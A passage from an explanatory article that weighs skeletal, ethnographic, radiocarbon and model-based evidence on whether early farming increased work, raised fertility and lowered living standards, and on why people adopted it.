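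The damaged bones and teeth of early farmers are therefore poor evidence for the epidemics that Diamond describes. Those epidemics were still an indirect result of farming, since cities of several hundred thousand people could not have fed themselves by foraging. Anyone who counts measles as a harm of farming is comparing foragers with city dwellers who lived thousands of years after the first farmers.

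## Evidence on how hard early farmers worked

Disease is only part of the case that farming made lives worse. Sahlins and Harari thought it also meant harder work. The evidence on workload comes from the bones of early farmers and from studies of living people who are moving from foraging to farming.

### How bones respond to load

Bone grows thicker and changes shape where muscles and impacts repeatedly strain it. Strain during childhood and adolescence has the greatest effect, so an adult's bones partly reflect work done in youth.

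Researchers estimate a bone's strength from the outline of a slice through its shaft. Material far from the centre resists bending and twisting much better than material near it. For a solid round rod, resistance to twisting depends on a quantity called J, which equals πr⁴/2, where r is the radius. A rod that is 10% wider contains 21% more material, but its J is 46% higher. Real bones are not round, so researchers calculate the resistance to bending in the strongest and weakest directions. They add the two values to get J and divide one by the other to describe the bone's shape. Running bends the shin mainly from front to back, so runners' shins tend to be deeper in that direction. Researchers also adjust J for body size, since a bigger body needs stronger bones for the same activity.

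### Arms and shins in central Europe

Men's bones respond more than women's to the same exercise, so comparing ancient women with men makes the women's work look lighter than it was. In *Prehistoric women's manual labor exceeded that of athletes*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2017) instead compared women from central and southeastern European farming communities with living women whose exercise habits they knew, including Cambridge University rowers who trained for up to 21 hours a week. They laser-scanned the ancient women's shin bones, made silicone moulds of their upper-arm bones and CT-scanned the living women.

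The table gives the average J for each group after adjustment for body size, with the number of women in brackets.

| Group | Right upper arm | Shin |
|---|---|---|
| Neolithic (about 5300–4600 BC) | 18.8 (27) | 35.1 (31) |
| Bronze Age (about 2300–1450 BC) | 18.5 (28) | 31.7 (30) |
| Iron Age (about 850 BC–AD 100) | 20.7 (14) | 34.0 (17) |
| Medieval (about AD 800–850) | 13.2 (7) | 31.2 (11) |
| Living endurance runners | 17.9 (16) | 46.4 (18) |
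| Living footballers | 15.0 (10) | 41.4 (11) |
| Living rowers | 16.8 (16) | 36.0 (16) |
| Living women who did little sport | 13.7 (35) | 33.8 (37) |

Until about AD 100, farming women had stronger upper arms on average than all three groups of athletes. This period covers roughly the first 5,500 years of farming in the region, although no sample comes from the 2,300 years between the Neolithic and Bronze Age groups. The farming women's shins were about as strong as those of living women who did little sport, and much weaker than those of runners.

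Neolithic women's lead over athletes in arm strength is less secure than the averages suggest. Their arms were significantly stronger than those of footballers and non-athletes on both sides, but significantly stronger than rowers' only on the left, and not significantly stronger than runners' on either side. Macintosh and colleagues chose running as a sport that puts little load on the arms, yet the runners' right arms were slightly stronger than the rowers'. Strong upper arms may therefore partly reflect general fitness or build.

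The Neolithic women's shins also varied widely in strength. Some were weaker than those of any living woman in the study, while others were high in the runners' range. Women in early farming villages probably did quite different kinds of work from one another, and an average doesn't show this.

Much of the arm strength may have come from grinding grain. Neolithic women probably used a saddle quern, a stone slab on which a kneeling person pushes a smaller stone back and forth. In some modern societies that used saddle querns, women ground grain for about five hours a day. The later rotary quern grinds a kilogram of grain in about a quarter of the time and with about half the muscle activity. But the rotary quern arrived in the Iron Age, and Iron Age women had the strongest arms of all, so grinding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Women probably also hoed, harvested, carried water and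 looked after animals. In a University of Cambridge statement, Macintosh said the team could not tell which activities had loaded the bones.

A more serious problem is that the study includes no foragers, so it shows that farming women did heavy work with their arms, but not that they did more of it than women before them. Other research fills part of this gap. Macintosh and colleagues cite work by Sládek and others, who found that European women's upper-arm bones changed most when farming and querns arrived, whereas men's had changed most before the Neolithic, as hunting methods changed. In parts of the Americas, women's arms strengthened more than men's as communities grew more seed crops.

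Men's legs changed more than women's in central Europe. Neolithic men had shins about as strong as those of living cross-country runners, but by about 385 BC men's average shin strength had fallen to that of living men who do little sport. Farming men there seem to have gradually walked and run less over several thousand years.

### Toes and knees at Abu Hureyra

The best-known attempt to link early farmers' bones to a particular task comes from Abu Hureyra, a settlement on the Euphrates in northern Syria. *The Eloquent Bones of Abu Hureyra* (Molleson, 1994) describes the marks that daily work left on its inhabitants. A University of Houston summary lists big toes that bent upwards, shin bones enlarged at the knee, and heavily worked lower backs and elbows, all in women. Molleson concluded that the women had spent long hours kneeling at querns, toes curled under to push against the ground.

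Molleson (2016), a later chapter in *The Ordinary Neolithic People of Abu Hureyra*, adds that men more often had a notch in the kneecap that comes from squatting, and that each household seems to have had its own saddle quern. The toes are good evidence that women often knelt, and grinding grain on the querns is the obvious reason, though people kneel for other tasks too. One skeleton, probably a young woman's, had both the kneeling marks and the squatting notch, a combination Molleson thinks could come from pounding grain in a mortar. In Egypt, *Ancient Egyptian scribes and specific skeletal occupational risk markers* suggests that scribes' worn knees may have come from kneeling or squatting to write.

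Abu Hureyra also lacks a good comparison with foragers. People lived there before they farmed, but archaeologists found only isolated fragments of human bone from that period. Wild grasses had been a staple food, so forager women may have spent time grinding seeds as well.

Other marks on bone are even harder to match to a task. *Beyond dirty teeth*, a review of skeletal methods, warns that different activities can strain the body in similar ways, and that age and body size generally affect joint wear and muscle attachments more than work does. García‐Vargas, Macháček and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Limb Entheseal Variation in Modern Athletes and an Early Medieval Population*, measured the areas where leg muscles join the bone in 64 living sprinters, endurance runners and climbers. Only the attachment of one calf muscle separated climbers from runners, and it did not separate sprinters from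 endurance runners. Researchers would probably also struggle to tell hoeing from grinding this way.

### Weaker legs and conflicting joints

Evidence from leg bones often points to lighter loads. Ruff, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual decline in mobility with the adoption of food production in Europe*, measured 1,842 Europeans from the past 33,000 years. The front-to-back strength of thigh and shin bones fell substantially from the Neolithic to the Roman period, while arm-bone strength changed much less. Poor nutrition should have weakened both arms and legs, so the researchers think people were walking less. The start of the decline is uncertain, however. Archaeology's *Farmers’ Reduced Mobility Led to Lighter Bones* (2015) dates it to the Mesolithic, some 10,000 years ago, before farming reached most of Europe.

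Farmers on the coast of Georgia in the United States had weaker thigh bones than earlier foragers, and the difference was greater among women, according to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Developing Skeleton and Implications for Lifelong Health*. But *Variation in cross-sectional indicator of femoral robusticity in Homo sapiens and Neandertals* found no clear link between settled life and weaker thigh bones, because activity varied so much among populations with the same way of life.

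Weaker leg bones are good evidence that early farmers walked and ran less, but they don't reliably show that farmers worked less. Kneeling at a quern to grind grain for five hours is hard work, yet it puts little load on the shins.

The evidence from worn joints is also inconclusive. In *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, Stieglitz (2024) reviews studies of osteoarthritis, the breakdown of cartilage in a joint. Some found more of it among farmers, some among foragers, and others no difference. Broken limbs and other injuries below the skull were less common among people who farmed lightly than among foragers or intensive farmers.

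Foraging can also be painful work. The Tsimane of Bolivia attributed 29% of their muscle and joint pains to growing crops, 25% to carrying heavy loads, and 20% to hunting, fishing and gathering. Pains from hunting and gathering typically lasted longest.

### Time use among the Agta

Researchers can measure working hours directly in living people, which they cannot do with skeletons. The Agta of the northern Philippines live in small, egalitarian camps and often move between them. They fish, hunt, and gather honey and wild plants, but many now also work on farms. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* (2019), recorded the activities of 359 people in ten camps, including 142 adults. They noted what everyone was doing four times a day during daylight, which gave 10,706 observations.

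The share of work outside camp that was not foraging ranged from zero to 80% across the ten camps, and most of this other work was farm labour. The camps all belonged to the same people and lay in the same area, so comparing them avoids many of the differences in climate and custom that affect comparisons between societies.

Agta who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week outside camp and foragers 20, according to the University of Cambridge. The farmers also had roughly ten fewer hours of leisure a week. Women in the camps that farmed most had half as much leisure as those in camps that only foraged.

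The 20-hour week leaves out a lot of work. Across all camps, adults spent 29% of daylight working outside camp, 24% on chores and 12% on childcare, which adds up to about 55 of the 84 daylight hours in a week. Sahlins's estimate for foragers likewise covered only food work.

The estimates also rest on only ten camps. The fitted line predicts that women's leisure would fall by 28 percentage points of daylight time, with a plausible range of 12 to 43, if a camp went from all foraging to none. For men, the predicted fall is 9 points, but the range runs from a fall of 30 to a rise of 12. This is good evidence that women in farming camps had less leisure, but men may have lost a similar amount.

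Dyble and colleagues suggest that women may find it easier to join in farm work than hunting or fishing, which can take years to learn. They also suggest that men may already have been resting about as little as they could. The second explanation is less convincing, because men and women had about the same amount of leisure on average.

### Farming or markets

Few Agta own rice fields. Most who farm work on other people's land, planting, tending and harvesting rice, so their longer hours could come partly from working for others rather than from farming itself.

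Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, studied how markets affect work time, using 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small-scale societies, made between 1972 and 1987, and surveys from 14 industrialised countries. They counted housework, cooking and childcare as work, and classed wage labour, trade and growing crops for sale as commercial work.

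Men who did no commercial work worked about 45 hours a week, compared with about 55 for men whose work was entirely commercial. Women worked nearly 55 hours in either case. Markets could therefore explain some of the Agta's extra work, but probably not why the loss of leisure was clearest among women.

The comparison shows little about farming itself, because most of the eight societies already grew crops. The Efe of central Africa came closest to full-time foraging and worked the second-fewest hours overall, but they are only one group. Longer hours also did not necessarily mean more physical effort. By Bhui and colleagues' estimates, men who produced mainly for their own households may have used the most energy.

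### From living groups to the first farmers

The Agta foragers' short hours depend partly on farmers. The Agta sell or trade about half their fish and meat, and a kilogram of fish buys about a kilogram of rice, which contains around 3.5 times as many calories. Foragers with no farming neighbours would have had to gather more plant food themselves, so they may have had less leisure than the Agta do. But Dyble and colleagues think wet-rice farming yields much more than early farming did, so the first farmers may also have had to work longer for the same amount of food, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

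Evidence from other living groups is also a reason for caution. Stieglitz notes that activity varies widely among both foragers and farmers, though farmers are sometimes more active. Children in farming societies generally start work earlier than forager children, so counting only adults could understate any increase in a family's work. Macintosh and colleagues cite evidence that children in early central European villages herded animals, some perhaps from a very young age.

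The evidence that farming changed the kind of work people did is stronger than the evidence that it made them work more. In Europe, legs became weaker, especially men's, while women did heavy and probably repetitive work with their arms. Hours may well have risen too, but the best evidence comes from the Agta, a single people in a modern economy. If hours rose, women probably bore more of the increase, at least where they did most of the grinding and still had to care for children.

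## Evidence that farming raised fertility and population

Early farmers became more numerous even though many of them were probably short and often ill. Researchers infer that birth rates and population rose in early farming societies, and they call this rise the Neolithic Demographic Transition. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes the two stages that Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel proposed. In the first, cereals and settled life raised the birth rate, and the population grew by 1% to 2% a year. In the second, deaths, especially of infants, rose to match births, and growth stopped.

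### Young skeletons as a sign of births

Bocquet-Appel's evidence comes from cemeteries, where the ages of the dead depend heavily on the birth rate. He divides the number of people who died between the ages of 5 and 19 by the number who died at 5 or older. He leaves out younger children because their bones often decay and many societies buried them elsewhere. Teeth and bones show fairly clearly whether someone had reached 5 or 20, so he doesn't need to estimate adults' ages more precisely, which is difficult.

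Suppose that 15% of the people who reach 5 die at about 12 and the rest at about 45. If the number of births stays constant, 15% of the skeletons will be young. If births grow by 1% a year, the people dying at 45 were born into a smaller generation than those dying at 12, so the young share rises to about 20%. With 2% growth, it rises to about 25%. But the share would also be 25% without any growth if a quarter of the people who reached 5 died before 20. The method therefore works only if death rates among older children stayed roughly the same.

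Bocquet-Appel found that the proportion of immature skeletons in Europe rose abruptly, by 20% to 30% over 500 to 700 years, according to Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006). Bocquet-Appel and Stephan Naji then found signs of a similar change in 60 American cemeteries. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) repeated the European analysis in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, using 101 cemeteries and dating each relative to the local arrival of farming. The median share of young skeletons was 16% before farming and 27% after it, a difference that chance would rarely produce (P = 0.006).

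Converting these shares into births is harder. Bocquet-Appel (2011), in *When the world's population took off*, estimates that women had about two more children each. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports an estimated rise in the Levant from 4.5 to 10 births per woman, which would be among the highest averages recorded for any population.

Galeta and Pankowská (2023), in *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios*, show how uncertain estimates based on the ages of skeletons are. If 10% of all deaths in a population occur between the ages of 5 and 19, the share in a sample of 100 skeletons can range from 4% to 19% by chance, and most of the cemeteries in Bocquet-Appel's original European data had fewer than 100. Even with 50 adult skeletons, an estimate of annual growth has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either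 way.

Bocquet-Appel's formula also assumed longer lives than Neolithic people probably had. When Galeta and Pankowská assumed shorter lives, their estimates of annual growth were 0.6 percentage points lower on average, but their estimates of the birth rate were higher. The correction was generally largest for the cemeteries with the lowest growth, so it does not remove the contrast between foragers and farmers. The pooled cemetery data are fairly good evidence that births rose, but not of how much.

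### Population curves from radiocarbon dates

Radiocarbon dating estimates the age of charcoal, seeds and bone. Larger populations leave more of this material, so the number of dated finds from each century is a rough guide to changes in population. Because no measurement gives an exact year, researchers turn each one into a spread of probabilities over the possible years, then add up the spreads for a whole region. They also correct for the decay of older material. To stop heavily studied sites from dominating the curve, Downey and colleagues counted only one date for each phase of up to 200 years at a site.

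Stephen Shennan and colleagues applied this method to 12 regions of western Europe. In ten of them, the population rose significantly when farming arrived and later fell back. Some declines may have been as large as 30% to 60%, and they did not match changes in climate.

Downey and colleagues, who included Shennan, then combined 8,023 dates from 24 regions. After farming arrived, the population grew by an average of 0.17% a year for 420 years and then shrank by 0.024% a year for about 840 years. At these rates, it would double and then lose about a fifth, ending roughly two-thirds larger than it started. The average decline was less than 1% per generation, so the paper's description of the declines as "catastrophic" may be true only of some regions, such as Britain.

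The radiocarbon curve correlated strongly with the share of young skeletons in cemeteries (r = 0.86). However, the researchers had smoothed both curves, and any two smooth curves that rise at about the same time will correlate, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Pollen is more independent evidence. Seersholm and colleagues report that forest grew back in southern Sweden, Denmark and the Paris Basin around the time of the later Neolithic decline, which suggests that people had abandoned fields and pastures.

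The pattern also appears further south. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean. The population there began to grow about 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then declined for about a thousand years. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes repeated rises and falls around a long-term upward trend. The causes are disputed. Shennan and colleagues suspected that farmers had exhausted their soils or outgrown their food supply, whereas *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* links the cycles to climate.

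### Similar long-run growth among foragers

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly challenge the idea that farming sped up population growth. Using 7,900 radiocarbon dates, they calculated that the foraging population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, a rate that doubles a population roughly every 1,700 years. The population of Europe, where people were farming or beginning to farm, grew at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the global climate or human biology set this rate, rather than the way people got their food.

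Zahid and colleagues' result is good evidence that farmers did not keep growing faster than foragers for thousands of years. But no population could have grown quickly for that long. Using survival rates from living foragers, they calculate that 4.11 births per woman produce growth of 0.04% a year and 4.15 births produce 0.08%. Over 5,000 years, the first rate multiplies a population by about 7 and the second by about 55. Births and deaths must therefore have nearly balanced in the long run among both foragers and farmers.

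A short burst of growth can make a lasting difference. If farmers grow by 0.17% a year for 420 years while foragers grow by 0.04%, the farming population increases by about 74% relative to the foraging population. It keeps that lead if both then grow at 0.04%. Zahid and colleagues accept that farming could have caused such bursts. In southern Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a considerable shift in the growth rate about 100 years after rice farming began.

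Radiocarbon curves may also understate the effect of farming on population, because they usually give a village and a camp equal weight. Downey and colleagues estimate that farming settlements held two to eight times as many people as forager ones.

Forager populations may also have grown in bursts. Page and French note in *Reconstructing prehistoric demography* that living forager populations grow by about 1% a year on average, while prehistoric ones hardly grew over the long term. They think ancient groups repeatedly grew fast and then crashed. If so, farming could have raised human numbers by making crashes rarer as well as by increasing births. However, Europe's booms and busts are a reason to doubt that crashes became rare.

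### Why births may have come closer together

Diamond's explanation was that settled mothers no longer had to carry their toddlers between camps. This would apply whether or not people farmed.

Softer foods may also have raised fertility. Frequent breastfeeding tends to suppress ovulation, so if farmers fed their infants cereal porridge and weaned them earlier, mothers could have become pregnant again sooner. Less breast milk and a poorer diet would also have made infants more likely to die, so earlier weaning could have raised both births and deaths.

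Better-nourished women generally conceive more easily, and farming may have left women with more energy to spare. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women’s subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, cite a comparison of the Hadza and the Tsimane in which growing crops gave a better return on effort than foraging, particularly for women. But early farming women in central Europe did heavy work with their arms, which would have used some of any extra energy.

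Children's work could have made large families easier to support. In *The Neolithic Revolution from a Price-Theoretic Perspective*, Guzmán and Weisdorf contrast the !Kung, who traditionally did not work until they married in their late teens or around 20, with farmers' children in the Gambia, who work the land from age 10. Children's work would not directly shorten the gap between births, but parents might want more children, or older children might take over some of their mothers' work.

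Archaeologists can hardly test the effects of settling down, eating more starch and putting children to work separately, because people often made these changes at around the same time.

### More births and more child deaths among the Agta

The Agta are foragers in the Philippines who increasingly farm, so researchers can observe such changes as they happen. In *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016) tested the blood of 345 Agta and compared camps that differed in how settled they were. Viral infections, parasitic worms and child deaths were more common in settled camps, but settled women had enough additional births that they still had more surviving children. Women who took part in farming also had more births and more surviving children.

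Page and French also report interviews with 117 mothers. Those who never moved camp during two years of fieldwork had almost two more births on average than those who moved at least once. Mothers who spent more than three-quarters of their working time foraging had 1.4 fewer births than other mothers of the same age. Settled women were also heavier for their height, and heavier women had more children, which supports the explanation based on mothers' energy.

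The Agta are the best direct evidence that people can become less healthy and leave more descendants at the same time, but the comparison does not prove that settling caused the extra births. A family with many small children may find it harder to move, so large families could be a cause of settling as well as a result. The Agta can also get rice from neighbouring farmers, which the first people to settle could not do.

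In 2024 Page and colleagues compared 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. They estimated that women had 4.6 births over their lives in forager societies, 5.6 in societies with simple farming, and 4.1 in societies with intensive farming. The estimates overlapped widely, so there was no sign that farming societies as a whole had more births.

The researchers found a different pattern when they compared women within the same society. The table shows how expected births differed for women one standard deviation above their society's average on each measure.

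| Measure | Difference in births | Plausible range (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work spent farming | +0.33 | +0.05 to +0.60 |
| Share of diet from farming | +0.21 | +0.02 to +0.42 |
| Share of work spent foraging | −0.35 | −0.87 to +0.13 |
| Share of work done for wages | −0.32 | −0.56 to −0.07 |
| Years of education | −0.47 | −0.83 to −0.15 |

Women who farmed more tended to have more children, but the link was weak or absent in some societies. Schooling and wage work were associated with fewer children. Intensive farmers are often more involved in markets, which may explain why their societies did not have more births overall. Early farmers had no schools or wages, so the low birth rates of some modern farmers are poor evidence about them. But the study also weakens the case for the common practice of assigning ancient farmers a higher birth rate than ancient foragers, since mobility,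 wealth and local customs can matter as much as the source of food.

### Faster growth with more child deaths

A farming population can lose more children than a foraging one and still grow faster, even without twice as many births. The calculation below uses invented but plausible numbers. It assumes that half of all children are girls and that everyone who reaches adulthood has children.

| | Foragers | Farmers |
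|---|---|---|
| Births per woman | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Children who reach adulthood | 45% | 38% |
| Children who die, per woman | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Children who survive, per woman | 2.16 | 2.47 |
| Growth per generation | 8% | About 24% |
| Growth over 20 generations | About 5 times | About 68 times |

Two populations that began at the same size differ by a factor of almost 15 after 20 generations, or about 500 years. The farmers would keep growing faster than the foragers as long as more than about 33% of the farmers' children survived.

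The birth rates are reasonable. Page and French cite averages of 5.6 for foragers and 6.6 for intensive farmers, although that comparison had too few forager groups to rule out chance. But growth of 24% per generation is much faster than most radiocarbon estimates. The European boom in Downey and colleagues' data works out to about 4% per generation. Around the Baltic, *Climate induced human demographic and cultural change in northern Europe* estimates growth of 6.1% per generation between 6,000 and 5,600 years ago, up from 1.9% before. Farming reached southern Scandinavia around then, but summers also became 2°C warmer, and the study attributes the growth to climate. Individual villages may have grown much faster than these regional averages.

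### How growth uses up the extra food

Carrying capacity is the largest population an area can feed with a given way of getting food. Farming raises it because a field yields more food than the same area of wild land. In the theory named after the economist Thomas Malthus, people with more food have more surviving children. As the population grows, each family has less land and gets less food per hour of work. Growth stops when people are poor enough that births only replace deaths.

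In its simplest form, the theory implies that farmers end up no worse off than foragers, only more numerous. Living standards fall below where they began only if something else changes too. In Guzmán and Weisdorf's model, children start to work. Parents divide their income between children and their own food and leisure. A child who works produces some of the food it eats, so raising it takes less of the parents' income, and parents want more children. The population then stops growing only when families are poorer than foragers were.

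In the long run, the food that an adult produces in an hour settles at

w = kn / (sT + cn)

Here k is the food a child eats, n is the number of births per adult needed to replace the population, s is the share of income that parents spend on children, T is an adult's available time, and c is the value of a child's work in adult hours. Land productivity does not appear in the formula because population growth eventually cancels any gain from it.

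Suppose k = 2, n = 3, s = 0.5 and T = 12. Forager children do no work, so c = 0. Farming raises yields by 20% and makes each child's work worth half an adult hour.

| | Population | Food per hour of adult work | Births per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| First generation of farmers | 100 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Farmers in the long run | 150 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Farmers in the long run, if children did no work | 120 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

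In the model, the first farmers gain, but their more numerous descendants eat less and get less food per hour of work than foragers did. The descendants work longer hours only if, as the model assumes, people value food and leisure more when they have both.

The model also assumes that parents have more children when they are richer, that families share a fixed amount of land equally, and that nobody finds new land or better methods after the first change. Early farmers in Europe could often move to new land, which would have delayed the fall in living standards. Better-off parents plausibly did have more children among early farmers, though today education and paid work are associated with having fewer.

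Another assumption is that the share of children who survive never changes, but in the Neolithic Demographic Transition, births stay high and growth stops because more people die. In the earlier example of a farming mother with 6.5 births, growth stops when child survival drops from 38% to about 31%, which means she loses 4.5 children on average.

Disease can leave the survivors better fed because it keeps the population smaller. If only one in four children survives in Guzmán and Weisdorf's model, instead of one in three, n rises from 3 to 4. Food per hour then settles at 1.0, the same as for foragers, and the population settles at 120. Hunger and disease therefore need not get worse together, and an unchanged average height does not rule out a large increase in child deaths.

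The skeletons do not clearly confirm the model's prediction that living standards rise at first and fall later. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock found stunted growth among the first farmers of central and southeastern Europe, who should have benefited according to the model. But those farmers were largely descended from people who had already farmed for many generations, so their growth is not a good test of the prediction. Guzmán and Weisdorf also set out to explain a 12 cm fall in men's height in the eastern Mediterranean, but Stock and colleagues' larger study of the Levant suggests that much of the decline there came before farming.

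## Models of why people took up farming

Population growth can explain why farmers ended up poor, but not why anyone chose to farm. Force is an unlikely reason. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, note that the first states in southwest Asia, which could tax grain, appeared about 6,000 years after the first domesticated cereals. If farming made people worse off, they probably got there through choices that made sense at the time. This could have happened in at least three ways:

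- Early adopters gained, but their descendants lost. The first farmers should then have been better off than both the foragers before them and the farmers after them.
- Each group gained by farming, whatever its neighbours did, but all groups were worse off once they all farmed. Farmers should then have spent much of their effort competing with one another.
- Adopters accepted less food on average in return for a steadier supply. They should then have eaten less but gone hungry less often.

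### Food per hour of work

*Let's go fishing* describes the traditional view that farming was obviously better and that people took it up as soon as they knew how. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) tested whether farming produced more food for the same work. He compared 15 estimates for cereals that recent farmers grew using hand tools to estimates for five foraging populations. He counted husking and grinding as work, and subtracted seed grain and storage losses.

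Bowles estimated that cereals yielded 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and wild foods 1,662, about 60% more. Most of the likely errors make early farming look better by comparison. Modern grain yields far more than early crops did, some of the farmers had metal tools, and recent foragers live on poor land. Bowles also raised the farming figures by 8%, because early farmers had more land to choose from. But the sample included only five forager populations, and their returns varied widely. In one statistical test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 0.5%, and in another it was nearly 8%. The estimate also leaves out crops such as squash, for which Bowles found no comparable data.

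Even if foraging was better on average, a little farming could have been worthwhile. Suppose foragers average 1,600 kilocalories an hour but get only 700 from the tiny seeds they gather when better food runs out. If farming a plot of good soil near camp yields 1,000 an hour, they gain by replacing an hour of seed gathering with an hour of farming.

Bowles finds this a convincing explanation of why people started farming, but not of why they came to depend on it. People would give up the least rewarding wild foods first and keep gathering the most rewarding ones, while new fields would be further away or on worse soil. Each extra hour of farming would therefore be less attractive than the last, unless something else changed.

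### Population pressure

People may have taken up farming because wild food ran short. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the economist Ester Boserup argued that growing populations turn to methods that get more food from each hectare, even if those methods take more work. Mark Cohen applied this idea to the first farmers in *The Food Crisis in Prehistory* (1977), arguing that foragers had become too numerous to live on wild food alone.

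*Spread of the cycles* explains why rising population density could lead foragers to farm. As more people forage in an area, each extra hour of foraging brings in less food. Early farmers had plenty of unused land, so an extra hour of farming brought in about as much as the one before. At some population density, an extra hour of either brings in the same amount of food, and above that density people get more food by spending some of their time farming. If the population falls again, they can go back to foraging. In this theory, farming is a response to hardship rather than its cause. Farmers may be worse off than their great-grandparents, but better off than they would be without crops.

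The theory predicts that populations were growing just before farming began. But Bowles and Choi cite cemetery evidence that the Levant's population had been level or falling for almost eight centuries, and that populations at sites in Europe and North America had been level or falling for even longer. Cemeteries give only rough estimates of growth, however. Some of the earliest farming also took place where wild food was abundant, as at Abu Hureyra.

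Food can run short without population growth. In *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, Rowthorn and Seabright (2010) doubt Cohen's claim that population growth caused a food crisis, because foragers could limit their numbers, including by infanticide. But they cite strong evidence of over-hunting in the Levant before farming. Population growth therefore seems unlikely to have been the first trigger for farming, while a shortage of game remains plausible.

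### Climate and seasons

The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, when the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, gave way to the warmer Holocene. The world's first farms appeared soon after. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that the two events were connected. The climate of the last ice age was dry and changed drastically over short periods, and the air contained little carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. UC Davis' *Cold Planet Stopped Agriculture From Developing* describes erratic swings between warm and glacial temperatures.

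It may be too strong to call farming impossible during the last ice age. Bowles and Choi describe settled foragers at Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, who grew wild cereals for a time 23,000 years ago. But the foragers stopped, and archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next 8,000 years, so the climate may well have ruled out lasting dependence on crops.

A better climate helps to explain when farming began, but not why people chose it. Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, objects that places nearer the equator had had similar conditions for tens of thousands of years without farming. He proposes instead that slow changes in the Earth's orbit increased the difference between summer and winter, which gave foragers a reason to store food and therefore to settle beside their stores.

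In Matranga's model, a band can use a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how strong the seasons are. The valley has no food in July, but in December it has γ more than the hill. A mobile band moves to the better place each season but cannot store food. A settled band stays on the hill and spreads its food evenly over the year. In the model, extra food matters more to hungry people, so the band prefers whichever way of life gives the larger product of July food and December food. The table uses γ = 0.2.

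| | July | December | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile, mild seasons (σ = 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.12 |
| Mobile, strong seasons (σ = 0.7) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Settled, with stores | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The band stays mobile when seasons are mild and settles when they are strong, although settling costs it 9% of its food. It switches when

σ = (γ + √(γ² + 4γ)) / 2

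which is about 0.56 here. The model assumes that storage is free, but the result does not depend on this. If rot and mice destroyed a tenth of the stored food, the settled band's product would be about 0.93, which is still better than 0.85. Once people lived beside granaries, Matranga argues, farming was a small step.

Using climate records and dates for the arrival of farming, Matranga found that farming arrived about 1,000 years earlier where the temperature difference between winter and summer was 8°C larger. This is a correlation, but the order of events in the Fertile Crescent also fits the model, since people there settled and stored wild food before they farmed. In Mexico and New Guinea, however, cultivation came first. Matranga's list of places that invented farming also omits New Guinea, which lies near the equator and has little difference between summer and winter.

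Storage evens out predictable differences between seasons but is less useful against bad years. Bowles thinks farmers faced more risk than foragers because they relied on fewer species. A forager who has a bad day can eat a neighbour's catch, but drought ruins everyone's fields at once. He estimates that unpredictable supplies lowered the value of farmers' food by 8% and foragers' by 2%. This illustrative estimate uses reconstructed maize harvests from Colorado and assumes that farmers ate two crops and foragers nine wild species. Still, it is a good reason to separate storing food from depending on crops. Foragers who settled beside their stores may have gone hungry less often in winter, while their descendants, who lived on one or two cereals, may have faced worse famines.

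### Farming and private property

Sharing can discourage farming. Bowles and Choi recount that about half a century ago, two men among the Batek, who are foragers in Malaysia, planted some rice. Other Batek harvested it and shared it with everyone, as their custom required for any large amount of food, and the two men gave up farming.

Bowles and Choi argue that people will clear land and save seed only if they can keep the harvest. Foragers found it hard to establish private property because their food was mobile and scattered. A family of five foragers used about 60 square kilometres, whereas an early European farming family of the same size could get more than two-thirds of the calories it needed from one hectare of wheat, an area small enough for the family to guard.

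In their model, two people meet and divide the food that each has brought. Sharers split food equally and fight anyone who has refused to share. Owners keep what they produced and usually leave other people's food alone, but they sometimes dispute who owns it. Losing a fight costs more than the food is worth. A lone owner has to fight every sharer, so owning pays only once the share of owners in the group exceeds

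b = [v(1 − μ) + c(1 + μ)] / 2c

Here v is the value of the food, c is the cost of losing a fight, and μ is the chance that an owner disputes another person's claim. If v = 10, c = 15 and μ = 0.3, the threshold is 88% of the group already being owners. The threshold is always above one half, and Bowles and Choi use this to explain why farming began independently in so few places. A group of a dozen households might cross the threshold by chance, but a group of a hundred almost certainly would not. They suggest that people in larger villages may have agreed on new rules together.

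In the model, farming could also spread despite yielding less food. Suppose foraging brings in 10 units of food and farming brings in 9, after farmers set aside 3 for seed. Losing a fight reduces the loser's payoff by 15 units (c). Owners dispute wild food 30% of the time (μ) but crops only 10%, because it is clearer who grew them. If everyone in a group behaves alike, their average payoff is the food minus μc.

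| Group | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers who share | 10 | 10 |
| Foragers who own | 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 5.5 |
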